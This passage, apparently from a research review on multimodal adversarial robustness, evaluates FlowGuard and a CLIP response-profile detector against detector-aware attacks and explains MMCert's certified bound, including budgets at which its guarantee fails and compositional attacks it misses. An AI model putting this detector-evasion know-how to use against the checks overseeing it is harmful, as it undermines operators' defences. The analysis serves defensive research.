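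The attack succeeded in 86.4% of attempts without FlowGuard and 11.2% with it, so FlowGuard blocked about 87% of the attempts that would have worked. The 11.2% is a joint rate, so it is easier to interpret than the result of the penalty test. With 200 requests, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 16%.

Average synergy was −0.31 for the attacks and +0.42 for matching benign inputs. Yeon and colleagues explain that the two inputs could have the same most likely first token while the probabilities of the other tokens still differed. That fits FlowGuard's method, which compares whole distributions. The result is decent evidence that matching on one token isn't enough to evade detection.

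However, neither optimisation took FlowGuard into account, so the attacker had a plausible idea for evading the detector but never checked whether it worked. The image and text were also optimised separately, each paired with a clean version of the other, so neither optimisation adjusted their combined effect. Yeon and colleagues call this the strongest cooperative scenario, but UMK, which optimises image and text together, succeeded in 96% of attempts on the same benchmark with no defence in place. UMK could also change pixel values by up to 16/255, compared with 4/255 in this test. A harder test would optimise both inputs together against FlowGuard's score.

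### Response profiles under detector-aware attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested their response-profile detector for CLIP-type models against attacks that account for it. The table compares these results with their standard results for the same type of image encoder. The last column gives the best of the four embedding-geometry measures described earlier, each tested against attacks designed for it. All figures are AUROCs.

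| Dataset and attack | Response profile, standard attack | Response profile, detector-aware attack | Best geometry measure, detector-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 | 0.741 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.996 | 0.786 | 0.708 |
| CIFAR-10, Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.651 |
| STL-10, PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.784 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.982 | 0.814 | 0.762 |
| STL-10, Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 | 0.711 |

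Averaged over the three attacks, the response profile's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.986 to 0.838 on STL-10. For CIFAR-10, this means that a clean image looks more suspicious than an attacked one in about 21% of pairs, up from about 0.5%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the remaining performance as substantial, and it is well above guessing, but the loss matters a great deal at a threshold usable in practice.

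In the earlier ablation, the detector caught 93% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a 5% FPR. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report the detection rate at a fixed FPR for the detector-aware attack. If clean and attacked scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.824 would correspond to a detection rate of about 37% at a 5% FPR. This is only a rough guide, because the real distributions may differ. Whatever their shape, the inequality used for FlowGuard limits the detection rate to at most 87%.

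The results also omit the attack's success rate. An image that passes the detector is harmless to the operator if CLIP still labels it correctly, and AUROC doesn't separate such images from successful attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't specify the objective that the detector-aware attack optimised either, so other researchers can't judge how strong the attack was.

This also makes the comparison with the geometry measures uncertain. The response profile had the highest AUROC in all six tests, but each detector faced different attacked images, so a higher AUROC could mean a better detector or a less effective attack on it. The response profile combines 43 numbers from four versions of the image, which is probably harder to optimise against than a single distance. Applying several attack objectives to each detector and keeping its worst result would make the comparison fairer.

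### What a certified bound guarantees

Adaptive tests give only a lower limit on how often attackers can succeed, because someone may find a better attack later. A certified bound gives an upper limit. It is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, even if the attacker knows the model completely.

Wang and colleagues developed MMCert, which they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. MMCert randomly keeps a few elements of each input, such as video frames or pixels, and runs the model on what remains. It repeats this 100 times and chooses the most common answer. If an attacker has altered only a few elements, most of the samples contain none of them, so the attack can't change most of the answers.

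Suppose that input $i$ has $n_i$ elements, MMCert keeps $k_i$ of them, and the attacker alters $r_i$. The probability that a sample avoids every altered element is:

$$\rho=\prod_i\frac{\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}}{\binom{n_i}{k_i}}$$

Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower bound on the probability of the leading answer and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Leaving out small rounding terms, the attacker can't change the chosen answer if:

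$$\underline{p_A}-\overline{p_B}\ge 2(1-\rho)$$

In one test, Wang and colleagues used MMCert to recognise emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, of which it keeps 5 and 1,000 respectively. If the attacker alters 8 frames of each kind, $\rho$ is about 0.61 and the top answer must lead by 0.78. At this budget, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test samples, while an older method extended from single-input models guaranteed none. If the attacker alters 10 frames of each kind, the required lead rises to 0.93. Wang and colleagues could certify nothing at this budget because even 100 identical votes can't establish a lead much above 0.85 at the 99.9% confidence level they use.

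The budget limits how many elements change, not how much each one changes. In a second test, where the task is to find the road in driving scenes, MMCert keeps 9,000 of 465,750 colour pixels. A lead can't exceed 1, so $\rho$ has to be at least 0.5. By the formula, the guarantee fails if the attacker alters more than 35 colour pixels. An ordinary perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 may alter all of them, so it falls far outside the guarantee.

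A stable answer can also be wrong. MMCert's certified accuracy counts only answers that are both stable and correct, but a user who receives a stable answer still has to trust that it is correct. Wang and colleagues certify class labels and image segments. Written replies are harder to certify because many different wordings can be equally harmful.

Certifying a detector in the same way would be counterproductive for small perturbations, because a detector has to react to alterations that shouldn't change the model's answer. Suppose the detector correctly passes a clean photograph of a mug, and a certificate guarantees that this decision won't change if an attacker alters up to 20 pixels. The detector will then also pass every adversarial version of that photograph with 20 or fewer altered pixels.

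The guarantee does not cover compositional attacks. When someone uploads an ordinary book cover and asks "How does this one end?", no pixel or word has changed, so there is no clean original whose answer could be certified.
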